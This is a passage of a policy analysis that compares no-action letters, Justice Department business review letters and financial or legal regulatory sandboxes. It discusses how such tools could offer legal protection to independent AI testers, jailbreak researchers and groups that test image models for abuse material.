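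This system drew criticism early. In 1970 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that the SEC turn the standards behind its letters on registering securities into public rules "to the maximum feasible extent". Where a general rule was not feasible, it recommended that the SEC consider rules that covered only illustrative cases and gave reasons. The public can usually comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect, but the staff settle a letter with the applicant.

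Letters also vary in how much they explain. The SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980) describes how one division stopped restating the facts and its position in its replies and began endorsing the incoming request instead. This must have saved time but probably made the replies less useful to later readers.

A collection of published no-action letters might be more useful for AI testing than any single letter. A university lawyer could find one about a similar jailbreak study and approve the project the same day. But someone has to request each letter, and the requests would come from organisations that can pay for careful drafting. The early letters would probably cover large evaluators and offer little guidance to a lone researcher with a paid account.

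### The CFPB's three policies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal law on consumer lending, has repeatedly changed its policy on no-action letters. It designed its first policy, from February 2016, to produce at most three letters a year but issued only one (CFPB, 2019). In September 2019 it adopted a second policy meant to produce more letters.

Under the second policy, the CFPB also approved templates, which let one organisation prepare the basis of an application for others. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, obtained a template for small loans in May 2020, and Bank of America then got a letter based on it, as regreport.info's *CFPB grants no-action letter to Bank of America on small-dollar lending* (2020) describes. The federal housing department applied on behalf of the housing counselling agencies it approves. A university association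 could do the same for AI testers, so that each would not have to prepare an application from scratch.

The CFPB's *Granted applications* lists at least six successful applicants for letters or templates. They include two of the largest American banks, a trade association and a government department, so even the more generous policy mainly served organisations used to dealing with regulators.

In May 2022, under new leadership, the CFPB announced that it was ending the programme. It called the programme "ineffective" and complained that some recipients had publicly claimed benefits it had expressly not given them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Scraps No Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Programs* (2022). The policy formally ended that September.

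In January 2025, the CFPB published a third policy to try to prevent such abuses (CFPB, 2025). The CFPB would not approve a letter for only one firm on any topic, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply too. It would post applications online for 60 days of public comment, forbid recipients to advertise their letters, and generally refuse applications from its former lawyers acting as outside counsel. Letters would expire after two years. These are sensible answers to the charge of favouritism, but each makes the procedure slower or less attractive to applicants.

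The CFPB withdrew the policy in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025), so hardly anyone had time to use it. The withdrawal removed the published procedure, but the agency could still offer similar help in other ways, as the policy itself had allowed. A company could still ask for that help, but it would not know what conditions would apply.

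### What Upstart's letter showed

The only letter under the 2016 policy went to Upstart, an online lending company, in September 2017. Upstart uses machine learning and unusual data, including applicants' education and employment history, to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The letter concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. It was to last three years, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that courts and other agencies should not defer to it, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Alternative Credit Lending Platform*. In return, Upstart had to report its results.

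After nearly two years, the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reported selected results. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average annual percentage rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% for every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. People with credit scores between 620 and 660, just below what lenders call prime, were about twice as likely to get a loan.

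Upstart produced these figures by running simulations that compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one, and the CFPB did not repeat them. The figures are evidence of what the software could do, but they do not measure what the letter contributed, because they do not compare lenders that had a letter with lenders that did not.

After non-profits objected to Upstart's use of educational data, the company agreed to appoint an independent monitor, which later found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. This finding is consistent with Upstart's figures. Upstart had tested whether its model produced wider gaps than the traditional one, and a model can approve more people in every group while still turning down Black applicants markedly more often than others. The monitor ended the arrangement because the two sides could not agree on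 how to assess compliance with the Act.

The CFPB also came to think that the letter had distorted the market. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a leader after receiving the letter, which outsiders seem to have treated as an endorsement. The CFPB renewed the letter in November 2020, and Upstart's shares began trading the next month, valuing the company at $1.88 billion. The timing is only weak evidence that the letter helped, since the CFPB may have picked a company that would have succeeded anyway. The equivalent danger in AI testing is that a red-teaming firm would advertise its letter as a government endorsement.

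The end of the arrangement is the most useful part for AI, because Upstart had to choose between keeping its legal protection and updating its model. It wanted to make substantial changes, which required a modified letter, and the CFPB did not have enough time to review them. Upstart therefore asked to give up its protection. JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022) dates that request to May 27, 2022, and the CFPB announced the termination on June 8.

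### Which agency could write one for AI testing

Unlike financial firms, AI testers have no obvious agency to ask for a no-action letter, because different authorities enforce the laws that worry them and no regulator administers a developer's terms of service. The Justice Department is the natural choice for federal hacking and abuse-image offences, since it decides whether to prosecute them.

The Justice Department already issues advance letters on antitrust enforcement. Its Antitrust Division issued more than 150 "business review letters" between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year, and invited new requests in July 2026 after a five-year gap, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). A favourable letter typically states that the division has "no present intention" to challenge the requester's plan. The letter does not bind courts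 or private litigants, and the division can decline to answer a request.

Those letters could help rival AI developers test each other's models. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 covered only publicly released models, possibly because the companies feared that work on unreleased ones would attract antitrust regulators. The letters would probably help independent jailbreak researchers less, since antitrust law is not their main worry.

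Advance answers are rarer in criminal law. Congress ordered the Justice Department to provide them under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, but no similar procedure appears to exist for computer crime or child sexual abuse images. The department could still choose to answer by letter in those areas.

The only published proposal for a no-action letter in AI testing appears to be Riana Pfefferkorn's suggestion of a public "comfort letter" for Project B, in which a child-protection group tests an image model for abuse material. Mithani describes it as closer to the 2022 charging policy than to a reply to one applicant. Pfefferkorn ranks it below legislation because a later government could withdraw it, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. Another concern is that individual agreements would not scale, yet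 keeping out offenders who pose as testers requires slow vetting of each applicant.

HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department for a general policy on AI testing rather than individual letters. A general policy is better for ordinary jailbreak research, because thousands of people need the same answer and few would apply for a letter. Individual letters make more sense for Project B, since only a few organizations should do that work.

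*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why someone needs authorisation to test whether AI models can generate child abuse images. Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children are allowed to store these images but not to run such tests. The police are allowed to run them but can lack the money or technical skill. The paper therefore calls for "scoped, secure evaluation" by vetted institutions. A Justice Department letter could name one of these institutions, limit its tests to a sealed computer, and require it to destroy the images afterwards.

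Even so, a cautious charity might refuse to rely on such a letter. State prosecutors could still bring charges under state law, and a real child whose face appeared in an image could sue. American courts sometimes protect a defendant who relied on an official's assurance that conduct was lawful, but a letter that only promises not to prosecute may not count as such an assurance. Britain's statutory defence will be safer once ministers put it into effect.

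### Time, disclosure and cost

When the business review programme was last active, the Antitrust Division usually took three to six months to reply. Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages could now lengthen the wait. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) calls this too slow for urgent work on AI security. It notes that the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted only 18 days, so they could have been imposed and lifted while an applicant was waiting for a reply.

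A letter tied to a particular model version, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, could be out of date soon after it arrived. The solution is to describe the method instead of the model, for example as text prompts sent through an ordinary account with no attempt to reach other customers' data. Such a letter could remain valid after an update, but only if the agency accepted a fairly general request. Agencies resist such requests because they do not want to approve conduct they cannot picture, as the SEC's rules against hypothetical questions show.

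Requesting a letter also means disclosing a lot. The Antitrust Division requires "all relevant data" and anything else it asks for. A jailbreak researcher who followed SEC practice would have to name the developer, describe the planned attack and explain in writing why it might be illegal. If the agency refused, a prosecutor could later use the request as evidence that the researcher knew the access was unauthorised. Publishing the request would also alert the developer, which could close the researcher's account, and might give attackers a method that still worked.

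Nobody appears to have published what it costs to request a no-action letter. According to Just Security, legal review is a greater burden for start-ups than for large companies. An unaffiliated researcher has fewer resources than either. A university law clinic could help with a few applications, and a template could spread the cost across many users.

Congress can avoid most of these problems by writing the protection into law. In 2014 the antitrust agencies published a statement to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue, and Congress passed a statutory exemption the next year. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would do something similar for AI companies that work together on serious security risks. Companies could generally share information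 without waiting for a reply, but would have to prove good faith if somebody sued. The bill concerns only antitrust law, so it would not protect an independent tester from a hacking claim.

### Projects A and C with a letter in hand

Suppose the researcher in Project A, who studies jailbreaks through a paid account, writes to the Justice Department's computer crime section. The researcher names the developer, describes the prompts and waits five months. The department replies that it has no present intention to prosecute.

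The letter makes federal prosecution less likely, though it was already unlikely under the charging policy. State prosecutors can still act, and so can a privacy regulator if the model reveals personal data and the researcher mishandles it. Project A does not touch anyone else's system, but a person named in a published transcript could still sue for defamation.

The developer keeps all its rights. It can sue for breach of contract or, more probably, close the account. If the developer orders the researcher in writing to stop, the letter may no longer apply, because the researcher described access that the developer had not yet withdrawn. The letter would mainly reassure a nervous university lawyer. Written permission from the developer would do the same and would also deal with the larger risks.

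No-action letters are an even worse fit for Project C, in which a university team tests an AI agent that may stray into other companies' systems. A letter covers only the facts in the request, and the team cannot say beforehand which server the agent might enter or how. The department could approve a test limited to named websites, but the team would still need the site owners' permission, which would make the letter largely unnecessary.

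## Statistical studies of financial sandboxes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, included a form of no-action letter in a larger programme. In 2016 it opened the world's first regulatory sandbox, where selected firms try out new products on a limited number of real customers. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its work with innovative firms. Economists agree that the firms the FCA admitted did well but disagree about how much of that success the sandbox caused.

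### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists five entry criteria. An applicant must carry out or support financial business in the UK, offer something genuinely innovative, identify a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to test. The FCA can then use four tools: an authorisation restricted to the test, a waiver of particular rules, individual guidance, and a letter promising no enforcement action. It also sets safeguards to suit each product. For example, some early participants had to hold extra capital, and some that offered automated financial advice needed a qualified adviser to check that advice.

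The FCA initially admitted firms in seven cohorts, with test periods of six months. A case officer helped each firm design its test and understand the rules, and the firm sent the FCA a final report. Firms can now apply at any time. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives a target of 2 to 3 weeks for a first decision and 8 to 12 weeks for a full assessment by a panel of senior staff. Unsuccessful applicants get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.

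### Who applies and who gets in

The table groups figures from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 and 2 (2016–17) | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| Cohorts 3 to 5 (2017–19) | 229 | 76 | 33% |
| Cohorts 6 and 7 (2020–21) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
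| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27%. The most recent rates are less certain because some applicants may still be waiting for a decision, and the FCA calculated some figures by subtracting one published total from another.

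Firms admitted to the sandbox don't always test their products. Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report* gives an early count of 50 firms accepted in the first two cohorts, slightly fewer than in the table, of which 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that tested in the first cohort then moved towards a wider launch. That figure excludes firms that never tested, which have been the majority in some sectors. Over the sandbox's first several years, only 44% of the accepted firms in wholesale finance tested their product, and only 25% of those that wanted to issue investment funds as digital tokens.

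Most participants are young companies. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied 56 start-ups from the first five cohorts. Their median age in 2019 was four years, 52% were based in London, and about four-fifths had a male chief executive. Established organisations have also taken part since the first cohort, which included HSBC, Lloyds and the charity Citizens Advice (Ellis, *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*). *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) names Barclays, NatWest, Nationwide and the London Stock Exchange Group as other large institutions that have tested there.

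The FCA's other data on applicants combine the sandbox with a guidance service called Innovation Pathways. In payments, 94% of applicants were new entrants. In wholesale finance, 70% of applications came from London. Acceptance rates ranged from 23% for consumer investments to 48% for AI and 52% for general insurance. These differences could reflect the FCA's priorities or the quality of the applications, and the published figures don't show which.

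### How choosing strong firms can look like a benefit

A selection effect can be large even when a programme does nothing for its participants. Suppose 100 start-ups apply to a sandbox. Half are strong, with a 60% chance of raising money in the next two years, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The regulator admits 27 strong firms and 3 weak ones.

If the sandbox has no effect, about 17 of the 30 admitted firms (56%) will raise money. The 70 rejected firms include 23 strong and 47 weak ones, and about 23 of the 70 (33%) will raise money. Admitted firms therefore appear about 70% more likely to raise money, but the whole gap is due to selection.

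Regulators and journalists often publish sandbox results without a suitable comparison group. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* compared a 22% closure rate among sandbox firms with a 60% rate among new British businesses. But sandbox firms have already persuaded the FCA that they are innovative and ready to test, and many new businesses never get that far. South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC, reported that 16 companies in its sandbox had attracted 136.4 billion won of venture capital and that 38 had created 380 jobs, but it did not compare them with any other companies.

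Economists can remove some of the selection effect by comparing sandbox firms with outsiders of the same age and industry, but this doesn't account for differences they can't observe, such as better management. Comparing each firm with its own past is more effective, because a well-managed firm was probably well managed before it entered the sandbox too. This comparison can still mislead, since firms may apply just when their prospects are improving.

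### Fundraising before and after entry

Cornelli and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons of firms with their own past. They used a commercial database of investment deals from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. Of the 118 firms on the FCA's published lists, they found 106 in the database. They excluded eight that were large or belonged to large groups, along with others that had missing information, which left 56. Their basic model was:

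log(1 + money raised) = β × (after entry) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

The firm effect accounts for anything permanent about a firm, such as a talented founder, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changed for all firms at once, such as a boom in technology investment. Because firms entered in five cohorts, β measures how a firm's fundraising changed after it entered, compared with firms that would enter later. All the firms in this comparison eventually won admission, so differences between accepted and rejected applicants cannot explain the result.

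Cornelli and colleagues estimated that entering a sandbox raised a firm's funding by 14.8%, or by 15.0% when they allowed for separate changes in each industry. They then matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive, and estimated an increase of 15.1%. For the average deal, a 15% increase is about $700,000.

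They also estimated that the chance of a firm raising any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a summary by the same economists. This result is easier to interpret than the percentage change in the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and when a firm goes from nothing to something, that percentage depends partly on whether the formula uses dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues did get similar results from models designed for data with many zeros.

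*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version, confirms both main findings, that firms entering a sandbox raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise capital. It also reports that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

In the 2020 paper, the effect on funding appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and disappeared after about two years. Younger and smaller firms gained most, and much of the new money came from first-time investors and from Americans. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission acts as a stamp of approval for investors who know little about a company. They also find that firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, which suggests that the other firms benefited from their case officer's advice.

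The main weakness is that firms may enter the sandbox just when they would have raised money anyway. The FCA admits only firms that are ready to test, and a start-up with a product ready for customers is also well placed to approach investors. If firms apply to the sandbox and seek money within the same few months, their fundraising will jump at entry even if the sandbox has no effect. Cornelli and colleagues checked that fundraising was not already rising before entry and that early and late entrants were broadly alike, but both could be true even if timing explained the jump. Timing is less able to explain why firms gained less when their chief executives had relevant experience, so some of the benefit is probably real.

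### Admitted firms and similar outsiders

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to separate the FCA's skill in choosing firms from the help it gave them. They use "screening" for an admitted firm's advantage over a similar outsider and "momentum" for its improvement after entry. They paired each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen company from the same industry and founding year, which gave them 38 pairs for fundraising and 46 for company accounts.

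Their data show the selection effect. Before entering the sandbox, start-ups averaged 19 employees and raised money in 19.6% of quarters. Outsiders averaged 11 employees and raised money in 12.8% of quarters over the whole period. After entry, the sandbox firms' fundraising rate fell slightly, to 16.2% of quarters.

With controls for industry and date, admitted firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely than outsiders to raise money in a quarter. That likelihood fell by 1.4 points after entry, but the change was not statistically significant. Hellmann and colleagues also found no significant growth in assets, debts or staff after entry. In a separate comparison limited to admitted firms, they found weak evidence that assets and staff numbers rose after entry.

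The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error on the 1.4-point fall is about 7 points in each direction, so the range includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. A 50% increase fits less easily within that range, because firms in the Hellmann sample raised money much more often to begin with. The models also differ. Cornelli and colleagues compared each firm with itself, whereas the main Hellmann model accounts for a firm's industry but not for all of its permanent characteristics. Timing could bias the results of both studies.

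Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group, but apparently no study has used them. The FCA had turned down or lost more than 450 applications by the end of 2023, and it knows who made them. Economists could compare firms that were narrowly admitted with those that narrowly missed out. It would be even better if the FCA chose by lottery when it had more suitable applicants than places.

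Hellmann and colleagues also looked for effects on companies outside the sandbox. When one more firm from an industry entered, the number of new high-growth companies in that industry was about 9% higher two quarters later, and the number raising money was about 4% higher after a year. They suggest that newcomers copy solutions the FCA has accepted. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment.

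This is plausible but uncertain. Hellmann and colleagues tested nine time lags for each of the two outcomes, and only three of the eighteen results were significant at even the weakest conventional level. All three came after entry, as their explanation predicts. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. If the effect is real, comparing sandbox firms with outsiders in the same industry understates the sandbox's effect, because the outsiders benefited too.

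### Comparisons between countries

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had adopted sandboxes with nine that had not. In the adopting countries, total venture investment in fintech (financial technology) rose by an average of 38% and the average deal grew by 86%. The number of deals did not increase significantly, which suggests that the extra money went into larger deals rather than to more companies. With only eighteen countries in the sample, a few unusual ones could change the result, and Goo and Heo acknowledge that many other factors may have affected investment.

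The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published a larger comparison, *Funding for fintechs* (2021). It reports that fintech investment nearly quadrupled as a share of GDP in the three years after a country set up a sandbox. But fintech funding worldwide grew by an average of 45% a year between 2010 and 2020, according to the same paper, and at that rate funding triples in three years even without a sandbox. With controls for countries' level of development and other economic conditions, the paper estimates that investment was about 75% higher as a share of GDP in the years after a sandbox opened than in the years before.

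*Shopping for Convenience?* (Ojeda Plasencia, 2023) found no significant link in Europe between sandboxes and investment in fintech companies from 2013 to 2021. As a master's thesis, it deserves less weight than the published work, but it shows that the result depends on the countries and years studied.

Country comparisons have their own selection effect, because governments are more likely to open a sandbox when their fintech industry is growing or when they have decided to promote it, often with tax relief and other support at the same time. These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than the studies of British firms. No new estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to have resolved the disagreement.

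### What nobody measured

All these studies measure the success of companies, mostly by the money they raised. None measures whether customers lost money, complained more or received better products, and a company can attract investors with a product that harms its customers. Cornelli and colleagues said in 2020 that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability, and cautioned that their results did not prove sandboxes were good for society overall.

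The studies also do not show whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it learned, which was one of the main arguments for having a sandbox, or whether working closely with firms made it more lenient towards them. They do not weigh the benefits against the cost of case officers, which regulated firms pay through levies.

The FCA has presented the findings as more favourable than they are. In its anniversary review, it says that sandbox firms are 50% more likely than their peers to raise funding and raise 15% more on average, but does not mention that the effect faded or that another study found no significant gain after entry. It also reports that eight out of ten firms found its services useful, which is a fair measure of satisfaction only among the firms themselves.

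### Research with no product and no investors

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites the finance studies by Cornelli and colleagues and by Goo and Heo as evidence that investors welcome lower regulatory risk. Their findings may apply to a start-up that sells an AI product or even red-teaming services, but not to an academic or a volunteer who tests other people's models, since neither is trying to raise venture capital.

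The finding about advice is more relevant. If case officers helped most where the chief executive had no legal or financial background, they might also help a researcher who has no lawyer. An official who could explain which tests were risky and how to change them would be useful to the researcher in Project A, who studies jailbreaks through a paid account. But an advice service could provide this without the rest of a sandbox. The stamp of approval might also be useful outside finance by reassuring a university's legal office or a charity that funds research, though no study has tested this.

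Admission to the FCA's sandbox did not oblige private companies to serve a firm. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reports that banks refused services to some firms in the first two cohorts. An AI developer could likewise close the account of a tester admitted to an AI sandbox.

The entry criteria would also have to change, because a jailbreak study offers consumers no new service and has no launch to prepare for. Charities can enter a sandbox, as Citizens Advice did, but the FCA's criteria require even a charity to carry out or support financial business. Researchers applying to a sandbox would instead have to explain what flaw they were looking for, who would benefit if they found it, and how they would prevent harm.

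Limited capacity is a bigger obstacle. The FCA accepted 172 sandbox applications in about seven and a half years, while there are thousands of independent AI testers. A programme as small as the FCA's, like individual no-action letters, would suit Project B, the test for child abuse images, better than ordinary jailbreak research.

A regulator that tried a sandbox for AI safety research would need different measures of success from those used for financial sandboxes. It could count completed tests, the flaws developers fixed because of them, the accounts developers closed and any leaks of dangerous material. It should also keep the same records for suitable applicants who were not admitted, preferably after a lottery decided who got in. Without that comparison, a sandbox that admitted only well-known laboratories would seem to produce excellent research, most of which those laboratories would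 have done anyway.

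## Case studies of sandbox capture and of the rules that followed

The statistical studies measured what happened to companies in sandboxes but left out what happened to the regulators. Critics have explained in detail how a sandbox could encourage regulatory capture, but well-documented cases are rare, and none of those examined here proves that a sandbox did so. The sandbox with the fullest public record, for legal services in Utah, raises a different concern, because the participants' established competitors gained influence over the programme.

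### How participants could capture a regulator

In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2025) describes how regulators can be captured without bribery. A regulator that gets most of its information from companies, and rarely consults independent researchers or consumer groups, is likely to adopt the companies' view of the world. Complicated technology makes this worse, because officials without technical training cannot easily check what companies tell them.

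The companies in a sandbox are also unrepresentative. A firm that designed its product to comply with existing law has no reason to apply, and neither does a firm that believes the law does not cover it. Officials therefore learn mostly about companies that want an exception.

Admitting a firm to a sandbox also gives the regulator a stake in the firm's success. Officials who chose the firm and helped design its test will look foolish if the firm later harms customers. Allen fears that they will become "cheerleaders" for the firm and be slow to share bad news with other agencies.

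Knight and Mitchell, two scholars who broadly favour sandboxes, are more worried about the firms left outside. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, they point out that a sandbox must offer participants something valuable, which puts their rivals at a disadvantage. A participant can ask an official what a rule means, while its competitor has to pay a lawyer for a less certain answer. Participants then have a reason to lobby for fewer admissions, since the privilege is worth more when few firms hold it. This argument follows the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries use regulation to keep out new competitors.

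Governments may also weaken protections to attract business, even if no company asks them to. A sandbox signals that a country is "open for business", but the signal loses value as other countries copy it, which tempts each government to offer looser rules than its neighbours. Allen thinks this rivalry could also discourage regulators from working together. An international network of financial regulators tried to run joint tests from 2020. Nine of the 38 applications passed the assessment, two firms reached live testing, and there was no second round. Rivalry may have contributed, but numbers would have been low anyway because each applicant also had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose.

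*Caught in quicksand* (Johnson, 2022) extends the concern beyond finance. It treats a sandbox as a kind of approval system in which officials apply broad standards, use discretion and exchange information with the firms they supervise. In any industry, it therefore matters which firms get in and who supervises them after they leave.

The information problem would be severe in an AI sandbox open only to developers, because developers know far more about their models than any official does. Independent testers could reduce it by supplying evidence that the developer did not select. That is a reason to admit them, or at least consult them, even if they need no legal relief.

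### The defenders' replies

Defenders see close contact between officials and companies as the purpose of a sandbox. CIPL (2025), a think tank that works on data policy, calls it "collaborative compliance" and argues that traditional, static regulation cannot keep up with AI by itself. Knight (2021), in *Fintech Sandboxes*, adds that the contact helps companies build products that comply with the law from the start. On an American Banker podcast, he answered the complaint that sandboxes shield start-ups from rules that banks must follow. He said that banks can apply too and that participants remain liable if they break the law. That liability is only partly reassuring, since some sandboxes can waive the rule in question.

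To guard against favouritism, Knight and Mitchell propose that regulators use objective entry criteria, explain refusals, keep tests no longer than necessary and publish what they learn without revealing trade secrets. They also propose that regulators treat a company's earlier admission as a reason to admit similar competitors, and remind enforcement staff that a firm outside the sandbox may be acting in equally good faith.

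Objective criteria prevent favouritism best when they leave officials no discretion. From December 2016 to September 2020, Australia let any company that met its conditions test certain financial products without a licence, provided the company notified the regulator. The conditions limited the number of customers and required the company to have enough resources to compensate them if something went wrong. Australia then replaced this scheme with one that also requires a product to be innovative and benefit the public. Officials have 30 days to block an applicant that fails either test. The new tests may keep out useless products, but they also bring back the discretion that makes favouritism possible.

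A fair comparison also has to include the lobbying that happens without a sandbox, since companies already meet regulators, respond to consultations and hire former officials. A sandbox at least produces an application, a test plan and some results, which could make companies' influence easier to trace if the public can see them. Under the *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, a model law that the conservative group ALEC offers to American states, people could request applications with commercially harmful details removed, but officials could review those applications in closed meetings.

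Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who studies experimental legislation, has argued that governments often run legal experiments without the methods that would make the results reliable. Other regulators can learn little from a sandbox with no stated question, comparison group or planned evaluation, even if everyone involved behaves honestly. Time limits do not solve this, because a regulator can end a test on schedule and still not know whether the relaxed rule was better than the old one.

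### Utah's legal-services sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox in August 2020, separate from the state's financial sandbox and its later AI programme. Participants could do things the ordinary rules forbid, such as having non-lawyer owners or giving legal help through software. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024 the sandbox had 51 authorised providers, which had delivered 76,216 services. Lawyers, their employees or document software with a lawyer's involvement delivered about four-fifths of those services.

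By then the office running the sandbox had received 14 complaints, about one for every 5,400 services. Nine were about one of the three harms the office regulates: a wrong legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights, or an unnecessary purchase.

These numbers are encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of bad legal advice. End-of-life planning, which includes wills, was the largest category of service for most of the first year and a half, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. The office also states on its *Sandbox Complaint Form* that it does not help resolve individual complaints, so unhappy clients have little reason to fill it in. If one service in every hundred had harmed a client, or about 760 in all, nine complaints about harm would mean that one harmed client in 85 complained, which is quite possible.

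The office also arranged three audits, which found no material harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. Under the audit procedure, the provider gathers 20 case files and two Utah lawyers review them. Three audits of that size would cover 60 files. Even if those files were a random sample, finding no harm in any of them would be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 5%.

These providers are also hard to compare with ordinary lawyers. LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) describes an earlier study that found new providers in Utah and Arizona did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers. But Cornett and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on traditional legal services.

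The sandbox's own rules changed several times, as Cornett and colleagues describe in their report on how it operated.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Administration moves from the Court to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body |
| March 2023 | New providers must show that they will reach underserved communities; the vetting committee must hold public meetings |
| September 2024 | Providers must reach underserved people in Utah specifically, and existing ones that do not must leave |
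| February 2025 | A flat annual fee of $5,000 replaces one based mainly on revenue |

Many of these changes are consistent with capture by the legal profession rather than by the sandbox's participants. Ordinary lawyers compete with some sandbox providers, and their professional body now runs the office and pays its director. The Court's 2023 changes responded to feedback largely from the Bar, and people who led the sandbox said that resistance within the profession had helped shape it. An undated feedback form from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation, posted on the Bar's website, lists only seven providers. This pattern is close to Stigler's prediction that an established industry will gain influence over who may compete with it.

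The changes also have an innocent explanation. The office was short of staff and money, and the Court said low-risk providers were using a disproportionate share of its time. Asking providers to serve people who cannot afford lawyers is a reasonable public aim. The Court also kept the final decision on every admission and ordered that more members of the public join the vetting committee. The changes show a serious risk of capture by established lawyers, but they do not prove that capture occurred.

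Utah's sandbox office published more than most sandboxes do, issuing reports in nearly every month from October 2020 to January 2024. In early 2025 it removed them from its website without explanation and put up a single table with fewer figures. It also takes down a provider's authorisation documents when the provider leaves, so the cases that ended early are now among the hardest to study.

Outsiders can attend the vetting committee's meetings, but the members discuss in closed session whether to recommend an applicant. As of June 2024, the Court had never refused an applicant the committee recommended. Opponents of an admission would therefore have had little chance to influence it once the committee had decided.

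The evaluators also have a stake in the result. They work for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, and Utah based its sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published in 2019. IAALS calls itself an "independent third-party evaluator", though it does not hide its link to the model. In its reports it criticises the delays, the confusing documents and the loss of published data, so it is probably reliable on those problems. Its favourable estimate that the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 in social value per dollar invested deserves more caution because it depends on the evaluators' assumptions.

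The evaluation, which runs to February 2025, describes no changes resulting from the sandbox to Utah's general rules on who may practise law or own a law firm. Successful providers could get an annual licence within the sandbox but not a permanent one. The Court is due to decide what happens next when the pilot ends in 2027, so a provider that makes a large investment before then risks the Court closing the whole programme.

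Arizona allowed new kinds of law firm ownership without a sandbox. The study that LawNext describes found that the new firms there mostly served middle-income clients and small businesses. The only providers that mainly served poor people were non-profits in Utah's sandbox, which could also waive the ban on practising law without a licence. This achievement may owe more to the waiver than to the sandbox, since a state could relax the same ban by a general rule.

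### Arizona's financial sandbox

In 2018 Arizona became the first American state to open a financial sandbox. The attorney general's office runs it and can give a company a limited licence to test a new product in money transfer, consumer lending or investment advice. The office has 90 days to decide on an application, and it limits how many customers a participant may serve and how much money each customer may put through the product.

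Few companies used it or similar programmes elsewhere. By November 2021, the only state sandboxes that had admitted any companies were the financial ones in Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), a free-market think tank. Together with the CFPB's federal sandbox, they had admitted 31 companies. The Pelican Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes Where Innovation Happens* (2022) gives a total of 38 by March 2022. Both organisations support sandboxes, so they had no obvious reason to undercount.

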